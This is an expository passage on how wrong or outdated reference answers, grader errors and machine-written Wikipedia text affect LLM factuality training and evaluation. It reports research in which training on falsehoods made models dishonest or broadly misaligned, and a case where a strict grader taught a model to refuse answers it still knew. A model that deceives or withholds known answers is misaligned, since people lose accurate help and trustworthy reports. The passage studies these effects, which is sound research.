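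Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed small amounts of wrong medical advice into ordinary training data. They measured honesty by whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. With only 1% wrong advice, a smaller share than that of faulty questions in SimpleQA, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% and Llama-3.1-8B's by 8%. On a separate test of deception, though, Llama deceived less often after training with 5% wrong advice than with none (21.1% against 25.7%), so the effect of small amounts is uncertain.

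### False answers that harm nobody

Training on harmless falsehoods, which include most errors in an encyclopedia, can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, just as training on wrong medical advice can. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues showed this in *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) by training Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules, sorted into five levels from small slips to nonsense. In maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, the effect was larger when the model had given the wrong answers less credence before this training.

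They then trained models on single false facts, such as that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union. All of the models stated the falsehood. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly each model still represented the true fact as true. The models that represented it most strongly as true were the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one of the two tests.

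The wording of the training answers also mattered. Some models learned from answers written as part of a coherent world in which the falsehood was true and had consequences. On 11 of the 12 facts, these models were less misaligned than models trained on answers that merely asserted the falsehood, and they came closer to believing it. This suggests a trade-off. A model may more easily absorb a patterned error as a belief if the error forms a coherent picture, while an isolated error that the model recognizes as false may have a larger effect on its behavior elsewhere.

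It is unclear how much of this applies to factuality training, because in the experiment every answer about the chosen fact was false and the models learned by imitation. Reward training may also filter out the most harmful cases. Only active wrong keys affect it, and a model rarely produces an answer it rates as highly implausible, so the active keys are likely to be plausible ones, similar to the experiment's mildest level.

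Even the 4% at that level is hard to interpret, because *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports similar rates after training on harmless material, including 5.9% for a set of aesthetic preferences. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that rewording the training prompts, for instance as requests for advice, can greatly change the effect even when the content stays the same. Results from long answers about health or money may therefore not apply to one-line answers about dates.

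A rate of several percent also looks unlikely when only about 3% of the answers are wrong and most of those are plausible. Smaller changes could still go unnoticed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that particular behaviors can shift substantially even when the overall rate is low, and warns that incorrect answers may reflect lost knowledge instead of a changed disposition. A developer who checked only factual accuracy could not tell whether the model's honesty had changed or why an answer was wrong.

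## When the grader disagrees with the reference

Most graders are language models, and their stored knowledge can conflict with the reference. Their instructions often don't specify which to follow. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), for example, a language model grades the maths answers that a program can't match to the reference answer. It has to judge whether each one is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer", but no answer can be both if the reference is wrong.

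### Graders with false answer keys

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often graders follow a key that they have reason to think is false. They took about 3,450 questions from four question sets and replaced the answer in each key. A random swap put in an answer of the same type from another question, so the key named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a false answer that suited the question, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. GPT-4o then wrote one sentence giving the true answer and another giving the false one, and the graders judged each sentence against each key:

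| Answer key | Answer to grade | Verdict that follows the key |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct |
| True | False | Incorrect |
| False | True | Incorrect |
| False | The same false answer | Correct |

Thirteen language models acted as graders, using the instructions OpenAI published with SimpleQA. Their accuracy is the share of their verdicts that follow the reference answer, whether or not that answer is true. The largest drops came on SciQ, a set of science questions. With random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

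Larger models were not reliably better graders. The two most robust graders, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-30B-think, are both reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. With random swaps on SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. But a reasoning model with 4 billion weights lost 40.0 points.

Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its drop on the same test from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 random-swap cases in which reasoning had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, and in all 50 the grader had relied on its own knowledge instead of the key. Telling it to judge only by the key reduced the drop to 34.1 points. They conclude that prompting helps only to a limited extent, which seems too pessimistic for plausible errors. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning cut the drop from 10.9 points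 to 2.3 on PopQA and from 8.4 to 2.1 on FreshQA, a set that includes questions about changing facts.

Several results suggest that the graders' stored knowledge is the cause. Graders departed from the key more often when the false answer was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one. They departed from it less often on questions whose answers change quickly. On questions where a grader's own answer differed from the original key, making the grader's answer the new key almost eliminated the drop.

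Lee and colleagues read this last result as evidence that graders follow the key when it matches their beliefs. But on these questions the original key contradicted the grader's answer, and the graders followed that key about equally well. Their beliefs were probably weak on questions they had answered differently from the key. Some of the conflicts were also slight. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the key had "separationism".

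### A wrong key and a knowledgeable grader

A grader that knows the truth can correct a wrong key by accident. Whether it does so often enough to help training depends on J, the chance that a true answer earns the reward minus the chance that a false one does. Let a be the share of true answers that the grader accepts despite a false key, and b the share of answers matching the false key that it accepts. If a fraction s of the model's false answers match the key, and the grader rejects all the others, then

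J = a − s · b

The true answer gains ground when s is below a/b. The table applies this to the SciQ results.

| Grader | Swap | True answers accepted (a) | Key's false answers accepted (b) | Truth gains if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 57.9% | 30.3% | Any value |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Plausible | 36.5% | 94.1% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | Random | 14.5% | 14.0% | Any value |
| GPT-4o | Plausible | 6.3% | 60.5% | 10% |
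| GPT-5 | Random | 8.2% | 98.8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | Plausible | 3.6% | 99.8% | 4% |

When the key is absurd, grading by Llama-3.3-70B or GPT-4o would on average push the model towards the truth. This is useful because the model otherwise learns nothing from a question with an inactive wrong key. But an absurd key does little harm anyway, since no model is likely to answer "Bing Russell". The wrong keys that a model tends to match are plausible ones, and the graders mostly follow those. If all of the model's false answers match a plausible wrong key, J is negative for all thirteen graders on all four question sets.

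These rates are averages over many questions. A grader tends to repeat its verdict on any one question, so it will override some wrong references almost every time and follow others almost every time. The rates may also overstate how well graders handle real errors, because the researchers kept a plausible false answer only if none of the thirteen models endorsed it when asked, while real errors include some that graders would endorse.

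Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied naturally occurring faults in 26 answers that a dataset's labels marked as incorrect but human annotators judged to be right. Graders that saw only the reference answers had to rely on stored knowledge to recognize these answers as right, and gave them an average of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, only about a third of full credit. Graders that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

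Most such faults arose because the list of accepted answers was incomplete, not because it contained false answers. In a larger sample, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were right, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. They therefore built a grader that accepts any answer matching the reference and checks the rest against retrieved evidence. It rejects far fewer true answers, but still rewards an answer that repeats an error in the reference.

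### An updated key and an outdated grader

A grader's independence from the reference does harm when the reference is newer than the grader's knowledge. For example, if a developer updates the reference after a change of prime minister but the grader learned from older text, a model that correctly names the new one may lose the reward.

The swapped keys can stand in for updated ones, since both contradict what the grader learned in training. With plausible swaps on FreshQA, GPT-4o accepted the answer in the new key 79.9% of the time and the old answer only 0.7% of the time. It would therefore reject both in about a fifth of cases, and the model would learn nothing from a question if this happened for every sampled answer. Because an outdated grader like this would very rarely reward the old answer over the new one, it would mostly delay learning. A grader that follows the key less often could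 do more harm.

The worst case is when the reference is false and the grader has learned the same error, for instance from Wikipedia. A true answer then conflicts with both, so the grader is unlikely to correct the error by accident. A developer who used a similar language model to audit the reference would probably miss the error too.

### Whether obedient graders produce more conformity

Lee and colleagues want graders to follow the reference more closely. That makes sense for measuring agreement with a key, but in training it also enforces the key's mistakes. If all of the model's false answers on SciQ match a plausible wrong key, J averages −0.96 with GPT-5 and −0.54 with GPT-4o. On those questions, GPT-5 follows the reference more closely and so pushes the model harder towards matching the wrong key.

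A grader that overrides the reference can also introduce errors, because most references are right. On SciQ, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer in 59% of cases where the reference was plausible but wrong. But it also accepted a plausible false answer in 31% of cases where the reference was right, so much of its apparent independence was leniency. If 97% of references are right, that leniency does more harm than good. GPT-4o accepted a false answer against a right reference in only 1% of cases.

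When the grader and the key disagree, the final grade should follow whichever is more often right in such cases. As in the earlier calculation for a model and a key, the less often the grader errs, the more likely the key is wrong. A grader working from memory on obscure facts should therefore usually defer to the key, while one that can search has more reason to overrule it.

### How a grader's doubts spread

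The cases so far concern one question at a time. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested what a model learns from its grader and carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

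Training on verdicts about single answers hardly affected answers to new questions. One artificial grader used an arbitrary fixed rule to accept 35% of wrong answers. After the models were trained with it, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, but only about the expected 35% on new ones. The models had learned arbitrary falsehoods one question at a time, as the theory of active wrong keys predicts for isolated facts. Correct verdicts carried over almost as poorly, since training with graders that knew the answers added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

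When a grader rejects most answers to one kind of question, the effect spreads much further. One grader, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, worked without a reference. To teach the models to abstain, the researchers made it so strict that it accepted only 35% of the models' original answers. Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about capitals of former states, and the grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known before, including that of the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had taught it to withhold answers it could still produce.

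The researchers then copied the verdicts of a less strict grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key would, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve. Llama refused 5% of the capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Replacing the single grader with a majority vote of five language models didn't solve the problem. The vote removed 85% and 95% of the capitals for the two models, because the graders rejected the same answers. But when the researchers showed the Qwen grader the reference answers, neither model lost any capitals. Showing a grader the reference can therefore protect a model from the grader's systematic errors, even if the reference has scattered errors of its own.

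### Reward models that guess

Some designs use the reference only in advance, to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the verdict from its own stored knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how such a model scores unfamiliar claims. They argue that a model learns a single guess to use in all unfamiliar cases, the one that did best on the unfamiliar examples in its training. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers drifted towards calling every unfamiliar answer correct, and one whose unfamiliar examples were all incorrect drifted towards calling every unfamiliar answer incorrect.

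A reward model that scores unfamiliar claims too high rewards a language model for inventing them. This is worse than scoring them too low, which makes the language model leave out some true facts. The researchers gave +2 for each correct fact in a long answer and −3 for each false one, so including a fact raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is above 60%.

Two reward models were trained from Llama 2 7B with labels from FActScore, but on different texts. The first learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which contained true facts that Llama didn't know, and it greatly overestimated the reward for unfamiliar subjects. The second learned from Llama's own texts, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and didn't have this problem. On biographies and plots of books and films, language models trained with either reward model produced about the same number of true facts, but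 those trained with the second produced far fewer false ones.

Because FActScore supplied the labels, errors in Wikipedia could still reach the reward model. An isolated wrong date probably has little effect, because the reward model can't look it up or predict it from a pattern. A falsehood that Llama had learned before this training is more likely to affect the reward model.

### Training on what the model already believes

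*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) goes further by using a model's internal beliefs to select its training text, and it trains by imitation instead of with a reward. Three models with about 7 billion weights wrote biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, which a program split into claims. One filter kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. The other used a probe on the model's internal activity to keep the claims that the model seemed to treat as true. The researchers merged the remaining claims into new texts of matched length and trained the model on them.

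The results for Mistral-7B's biographies were:

| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia's own text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's text, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

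The probe's selection worked best even though Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims in it. The researchers think that training on Wikipedia's text led the models to make claims about facts they hadn't learned. But keeping claims at random raised the score by almost 24 points, about half of the gain over the untrained model. On TriviaQA's short questions, the Wikipedia filter did slightly better than the probe.

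The claims that only the probe accepted were also vaguer. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, they included "Von Raumer died" and "Raumer published books", while only the Wikipedia filter kept the title of one of his major works. Vague claims are more likely to be true but less informative. The method also still relied partly on the reference, because the researchers trained the probe on labels from Wikipedia and scored the results against it.

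### Knowledge-level consistency training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid the loss of detail by rewarding a model for stating more of what it already knows. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. They put the supported claims on a checklist, with about eleven per question after filtering. They used both supported and refuted claims to train a reward model that scores new claims without looking anything up.

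In the best version, half of the factual reward came from the reward model's average score for the claims in an answer. A quarter came from the share of the checklist that the answer covered, and a quarter from not contradicting the checklist items it addressed. Smaller terms dealt with general quality, length and format.

Training Qwen2.5-14B with the full reward raised its FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2%, compared with 54.8% for a model rewarded directly with FActScore. Its answers also contained more supported claims than before training. With the reward model alone, the FActScore reached 69.6%, but the answers covered much less. On one test, a judge model preferred those answers to the base model's only 36.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the full reward. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step instead of 1,056, after about 20 hours of preparation.

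Li and colleagues describe the training as free of external knowledge, which is true only of the reinforcement learning stage. They used the same copy of Wikipedia to label the training claims and to run their FActScore test. A wrong entry can get onto the checklist only if the base model already states the same falsehood. This keeps out most isolated errors in Wikipedia, but the reward for coverage encourages the model to repeat any that get through.

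The reward model has a related weakness. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia supported about 552,000 claims and refuted only 26,000. Suppose that errors in Wikipedia caused some true claims to be labelled as refuted, and that these equalled half a percent of the number supported (an invented figure). That would be about 2,800 claims, or roughly a tenth of those labelled as refuted. The researchers also included each refuted claim three times to balance the data, so each of these mistakes would appear three times.

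The paper acknowledges that the method could reinforce the base model's errors, and says that the labels from Wikipedia reduce this risk. But the labels seem to add little to what the base model can already judge. On a balanced test, the reward model agreed with the labels 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the base model given a few examples. The method is also designed not to teach new facts, so it can't bring an outdated model up to date.

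Yue and Vance removed the reference from the reward. They sampled 32 answers to each question from a model before training, then rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of the samples agreed on, and for abstaining when the samples disagreed. On new questions, this did almost as well as training with the answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a scale of 100. Results for individual models and question sets ranged from 3.4 points worse to 2.6 better. Errors in a reference can't affect this reward, but if most of the samples agree on a false answer, the model is rewarded for repeating it, and no outside source can correct it.

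## Outdated entries and drift in Wikipedia

A reference can be correct when it is written and still contain false statements a few years later. This happens when the answer to a question depends on the date, but the question doesn't specify one. For example, the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?" is China for 1990 and India for 2025. Each answer stays correct for its year, and "China" becomes outdated only because readers and graders assume the question is about the present.

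Adding the date to the question is therefore a good test for outdated entries. It makes "China" correct, but not a wrong entry such as the 70 floors that Wikipedia gave for 70 Pine Street, because the skyscraper never had 70 floors. It doesn't make a reversed scientific finding correct either. Medical textbooks attributed most stomach ulcers to stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked them to a bacterium in the 1980s. The bacterium was causing ulcers in 1970 too, so a textbook from that year was already wrong, although its writers had no way to know. Editors can list in advance the entries likely to go out of date, such as office-holders, sports records and populations, but not the findings that later research will overturn.

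### How many answer keys are out of date

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated answers in five widely used question sets. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. They searched the web for the current answer to each on 18 and 19 July 2025. They also put the questions to eight models, and used a language model to judge whether any two answers stated the same fact.

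For question i, let yᵢ be the answer in the key, yᵢ* the current answer found by searching, and ŷᵢ the model's answer. N is the number of time-sensitive questions, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The three measures are:

- Dataset Drift Score = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*], the share of keys that differ from the current answer;
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ], the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the key counts it as wrong;
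- Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/N) Σ (1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ*] − 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]), which is positive if the model agrees with the current answers more often than with the key.

All three cover only time-sensitive questions, which make up 2% to 20% of each set. In the table below, the whole-set column multiplies the drift score by that share.

| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Outdated keys in the whole set | GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate |
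|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 22.1% |

The misleading rate ranged from 7.6% to 24.1% across the eight models. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five sets because it gave the current answer more often. Even so, outdated answer keys would lower its score on a full set by at most 4.5 points.

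The highest and lowest drift scores don't fit the paper's other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched the search result on 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where it didn't match the key. It therefore matched both on 60.7%, so the key and the search result must agree on those questions, and at most 39% of the keys can be outdated, not the published 64%. On Natural Questions, the same model matched either the key or the search result, but not both, on about 35% of questions, so at least that share of the keys should count as outdated, not the published 24%. An inconsistent judge could explain part of this. But both published scores are identical, to two decimal places, to the share of current answers that Qwen2.5-14B gave on the same sets, which suggests a copying error. The other three scores fit the rest of the data fairly well and lie between 28% and 37%, so about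 a third is a safer estimate than the published range.

Some apparent drift comes from bad searches, since human reviewers found the search results accurate in 89.5% of 105 cases. The drift score also counts every mismatch, including those caused by answer keys that were wrong from the beginning. But about one in six of the questions labelled time-sensitive probably wasn't, judging by a check of 150 questions, and including such questions lowers the score.

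### A training step with an old key

SelfAware's answer key lists China as the most populated country. The United Nations estimated that India overtook China in April 2023, so that answer was already out of date when SelfAware came out that year.

Suppose a developer trains on this question and the model answers "India" six times out of eight and "China" twice. The two outdated answers get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73 under GRPO's formula, while the six current ones get an advantage of −0.58. The model becomes more likely to answer "China". If all eight answers are "India", the question has no effect.

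Outdated keys are probably active more often than other wrong keys. A model may never produce an arbitrary wrong answer, but an outdated answer used to be true, and people wrote it down for years. For example, a model trained on several decades of text about China's population will sometimes give an outdated answer.

The errors in outdated keys also follow a pattern that a model could learn, even though each one looks like an isolated fact. If a question set was written in 2019, a model that always answers as if it were 2019 gets the full reward, while a model that answers for the present loses the reward on every question whose answer has changed. Questions whose answers haven't changed don't counteract this, because they reward both habits equally. The habit of answering for the past could then spread to questions outside the training set, so that a model rewarded for naming some countries'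 former leaders starts to name the former leaders of other countries too.

It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because Jiang and colleagues tested finished models and didn't train any on old keys. But they found that models released at the same time differ in how current their answers are. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B both came out in July 2024, but GPT-4o-mini favored the current answers on all five sets, while Llama favored the old keys on three. A model therefore seems to have something like a default date, which its training could plausibly shift. Mixing question sets from different years would make the pattern harder to learn.

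### Frozen copies and old passages

Developers mostly train against saved text despite these problems. A saved copy is faster to use than live search and provides the same evidence for a given answer at every training step, so changes in the reward reflect changes in the model. It also lets researchers compare training runs from different months.

Grading against a saved copy of Wikipedia becomes less reliable as the copy ages. A developer who uses FActScore's April 2023 copy in December 2026 checks answers against text that is more than three and a half years old. An encyclopedia that stops updating, as the AI-written Grokipedia did, goes out of date in the same way. A grader with outdated knowledge puts the check further behind current facts.

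A frozen copy of Wikipedia also contains nothing about events after its date. Rewarding a model only for claims the copy supports therefore discourages even true statements about recent events. If the model is instead penalized only for contradicting the copy, its statements about those events go unchecked.

Old passages can also override what a model learned in training. BoolQ pairs each yes-or-no question with a Wikipedia passage, and Jiang and colleagues tested eight models with and without the passages. Four of the models favored current answers without the passages, but all eight favored the old answers with them. GPT-4o-mini's share of current answers minus its share of old ones fell from +4.4 points to −14.9, and Ministral-8B's fell from +4.9 to −15.8. Each switch from a current answer to an old one lowers the first share and raises the second, so a fall of about 20 points is equivalent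 to switching on one time-sensitive question in ten.

BoolQ tests reading, so a model that follows the passage is arguably doing the task correctly. But a grader told to rely on retrieved text is also expected to follow it, so an outdated page can lead it to reject a current answer it would have accepted from memory.

### Drift between versions of Wikipedia

Replacing the frozen copy with a newer one changes more than the outdated entries. Some edits update a fact and others correct a mistake, and the two look alike when a program compares the old copy with the new one. In July 2024 editors replaced Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as British prime minister, and the old text had been true until that week. If an editor corrects a skyscraper's floor count from 70 to 67, the old figure was never true. A developer would want the model to keep the old prime minister as a fact about 2023 and discard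 the wrong floor count.

Edits that change only the wording can also change a grader's verdict. The program that Fan and colleagues used counts how often two names occur near each other, so an editor who replaces a name with "he" can lower the count. A grader that reads retrieved passages may receive different ones after someone splits an article in two. The same true answer can therefore gain or lose support between copies of Wikipedia, even though the fact hasn't changed.

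Some errors also take longer to correct than others. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which damaging edits lasted far longer whenever Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots were offline. Articles on minor subjects have fewer readers to notice a mistake. In June 2026, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested that AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). He would not let the agents edit articles themselves. His suggestion implies that some pages become outdated because editors miss the news. These are likely to be the pages on little-known people that biography tests such as FActScore rely on.

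### Machine-written text in Wikipedia

New copies of Wikipedia also contain text written by chatbots. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two AI detectors on recently created pages and on pages from before GPT-3.5. They set the detectors to allow about 1% false alarms, and both flagged markedly more of the recent pages. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the resulting estimate as over 5% of newly created English articles.

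Brooks and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, and later work supports this. *WETBench* (2025), a test built around tasks that Wikipedia editors perform, finds that detectors struggle to recognize machine-written text. Many editors also use a chatbot for only part of an article, which makes its contribution harder to detect.

Edits made with one tool, WikiVault, can be counted more directly on Korean Wikipedia because the software labels each one. WikiVault, which a Korean editor released in April 2025, uses a language model to translate articles from English and can also draft new ones from Google search results. Song and colleagues found that only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but edits made with it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of all added content. Most of these editors were experienced, and the articles were longer than usual and had many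 readers. But the editors produced text faster than the community could review it, so the community organized extra reviews and eventually limited the tool's use.

The translations also kept English Wikipedia's choices about what to include and how to present it. This matters if a developer compares language editions to find errors, because a Korean article written from Korean sources is an independent check on the English one, while a translation will usually repeat the English article's mistakes.

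Smaller editions depend even more on software, including simple programs that are much older than chatbots. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited 889 articles in a range of languages and flagged those that came from Wikipedia's translation tool or from accounts that looked like bots. It flagged 13.3% of articles overall and 41.5% in Swahili, but 7% or less in most European languages. The audit covered only articles on selected concepts, which people are probably more likely to write themselves, so the rates for whole editions could be higher.

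Even if a bot copies village populations from a census accurately, the figures go out of date, and a Wikipedia edition with many such articles and few editors will struggle to keep them current.

The web pages that models learn from have the same problem. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a large collection of web text used to train language models. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were Hebrew texts mislabelled as Yiddish.

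### Citations to machine-written sources

A Wikipedia article written entirely by people can still cite machine-written text. The French news outlet *Next* keeps a list of French-language news sites that consist mostly of AI-generated articles. Truong (2026) reports in *IA et faux médias*, an article for the association Wikimédia France, that the list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Wikipedia had cited 2,187 of these sites in more than 30,000 references and footnotes, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026).

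*Next* identifies the sites by eye, so some could be listed by mistake, but Wikipedia's editors found no false positives when they checked an earlier batch of about 800. The cited statements may be true, but probably nobody checked them before publication, so the footnotes give much less assurance than they seem to.

Chatbots also attach genuine sources to claims that the sources don't support. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* in which an AI-written passage cited real but off-topic German and French works. The French one was about a different species. Sage Ross of Wiki Education, a charity that helps students edit Wikipedia, says current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), he says that linking a particular claim to a particular source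 "is where AI usually completely breaks down".

A sentence with an irrelevant citation fails Wikipedia's verifiability policy, but a typical grader gives it the same weight as a well-cited one. The grader compares the model's claim with the sentence in the article and doesn't check the footnote.

Editors have responded mainly with bans and clean-up campaigns. In March 2026 Wikipedia prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except to polish an editor's own text or help with translation. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May, which allows translation only if the editor knows both languages and checks the result carefully. English Wikipedia also lets administrators quickly delete pages with clear signs of machine generation, but a high score from an AI detector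 alone is not enough evidence. Volunteers have to compare suspicious sentences with their sources one by one. For December 2026, French volunteers planned to clean up references to 31 AI-generated sites in 31 days, which would still leave more than 2,000 of the sites that *Next* and Wikipedia had found.

### Models checked against text that models wrote

These developments create a feedback loop. A model writes a sentence, and an editor adds it to Wikipedia or a website publishes it. Developers then use the page to train new models and to check their answers. If the sentence is false, a new model may learn it during pretraining and then earn a reward for repeating it. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of 51 papers on automatic article writing, found that these systems rely mostly on existing Wikipedia content, which reinforces the loop.

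A simple calculation shows what this does to a test score. Suppose a model is wrong on a share e of the facts it states. Of the corresponding statements in the reference, a share f came from the same model without review, and the rest are correct. The model agrees with everything it wrote, so the share of its claims that the reference supports is

(1 − f)(1 − e) + f = 1 − e(1 − f)

Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong (e = 10%). If the reference contains none of the same errors (f = 0), the model scores 90%, which is its true accuracy. If the reference contains 5% of them, the model scores 90.5%, and if it contains 40%, the model scores 94%, though its true accuracy is still 90%. At f = 100%, the model would get a perfect score, and no test against that reference could find any of its mistakes.

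In training, these false statements are especially likely to be active wrong keys, because the model itself tends to produce them.

The errors are hard to find because nearly every method for detecting them looks for a disagreement. CLAIRE needs another article that contradicts the claim, and SimpleQA's checks need a second person or website that disagrees. Neither method works if the other article is a translation of the first, or if both websites published a chatbot's answer. A grader that learned the same falsehood won't flag it either. Independent evidence can still reveal the error, such as a printed book, an official register or the building whose floors someone miscounted. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian on the Wiki Education panel, observed that chatbots favor free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship, which often contain the evidence needed to resolve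 the question.

For English Wikipedia, this is so far more a growing risk than a present failure. Most of its text is older than ChatGPT, different models don't make all the same mistakes, and editors review many of the additions. Models can also help remove errors. GPT-5 helped Bayer correct 35 of them. The risk is greatest in small languages and on obscure subjects, where more of the text is machine-written and fewer people check it. Ross says obscure articles also attract deliberate manipulation because chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly.

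Recent copies of Wikipedia contain more text that a chatbot may have written. A developer could avoid most of it by using a copy from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but that copy would have far more outdated entries.

### Dated questions and time-stamped databases

A more direct remedy for outdated answer keys is to put the date in the question. The answer to "Which country had the largest population in 1990?" will still be China in fifty years. Including questions about several years in the training set also removes the advantage of always giving the old answer, because the model has to answer for the year in the question.

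Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, generate such questions automatically. Their system, TDBench, starts from a temporal database, a table in which each row has a start date and an end date. One row might record that Barack Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017. The system then works in three steps:

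1. It selects facts that have a single answer at any given time. A country and a role, for example, determine one name on any date, although the name can change later.
2. It writes a database query with a condition about time. There are 13 possible relations between two periods, such as one ending before the other begins.
3. GPT-4o turns the query into an ordinary question, and the database supplies the answer.

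One question is which president of Brazil finished his term exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, whose term ended on 1 January. For a question about the present, the system selects a row with no end date. When a president leaves office, someone has to enter the end date and add a row for the successor. The answers to all related questions then update automatically. GPT-4o translated 91.5% of the queries correctly, so some questions don't match their answers.

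The dates also allow a stricter check. Kim and colleagues asked eight models about current facts from Wikipedia and told them to state the dates they relied on. On average, the models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time, but only 35.2% when the dates also had to be right. Gemma2-27B's score dropped from 69.3% to 32.8% under the stricter test. A model might correctly name the king of Sweden, for example, but give the wrong year for the start of his reign. An ordinary answer key would give that response full credit. Kim and colleagues built their measure for testing, but a developer could also use it in training and reward a response only when both the answer and the dates are right.

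Questions about a specific date or period are harder to answer by searching. On questions that combined several facts, such as who led the host country during a particular Olympics, retrieved Wikipedia passages raised GPT-4o's score from 79.3% to 89.9% but lowered GPT-4's from 67.2% to 35.4%. The search often returned passages about the right subject but the wrong period. A grader that relies on retrieval could make the same mistake, so it should base its verdict on the database row instead.

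With TDBench, nobody has to rewrite the questions, but someone still has to keep the database current. RealTimeQA, a question set based on each week's news, is no longer updated because doing so by hand cost too much. Rows taken from Wikipedia, as most in the study were, include its wrong entries and machine-written text. Many facts also don't fit into rows with clear start and end dates. Even the date on which India overtook China in population is an estimate, and another statistical office could reasonably give a different one.

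People will also keep asking questions without dates. A developer can handle these in training by telling the model the current date and grading its answer against the reference entry that was valid on that date. But some of those entries will become outdated while the model is still in use after training. The model then has to look up the answer or say how recent its information is, and it won't learn to do either from a reward based only on the stored answer.

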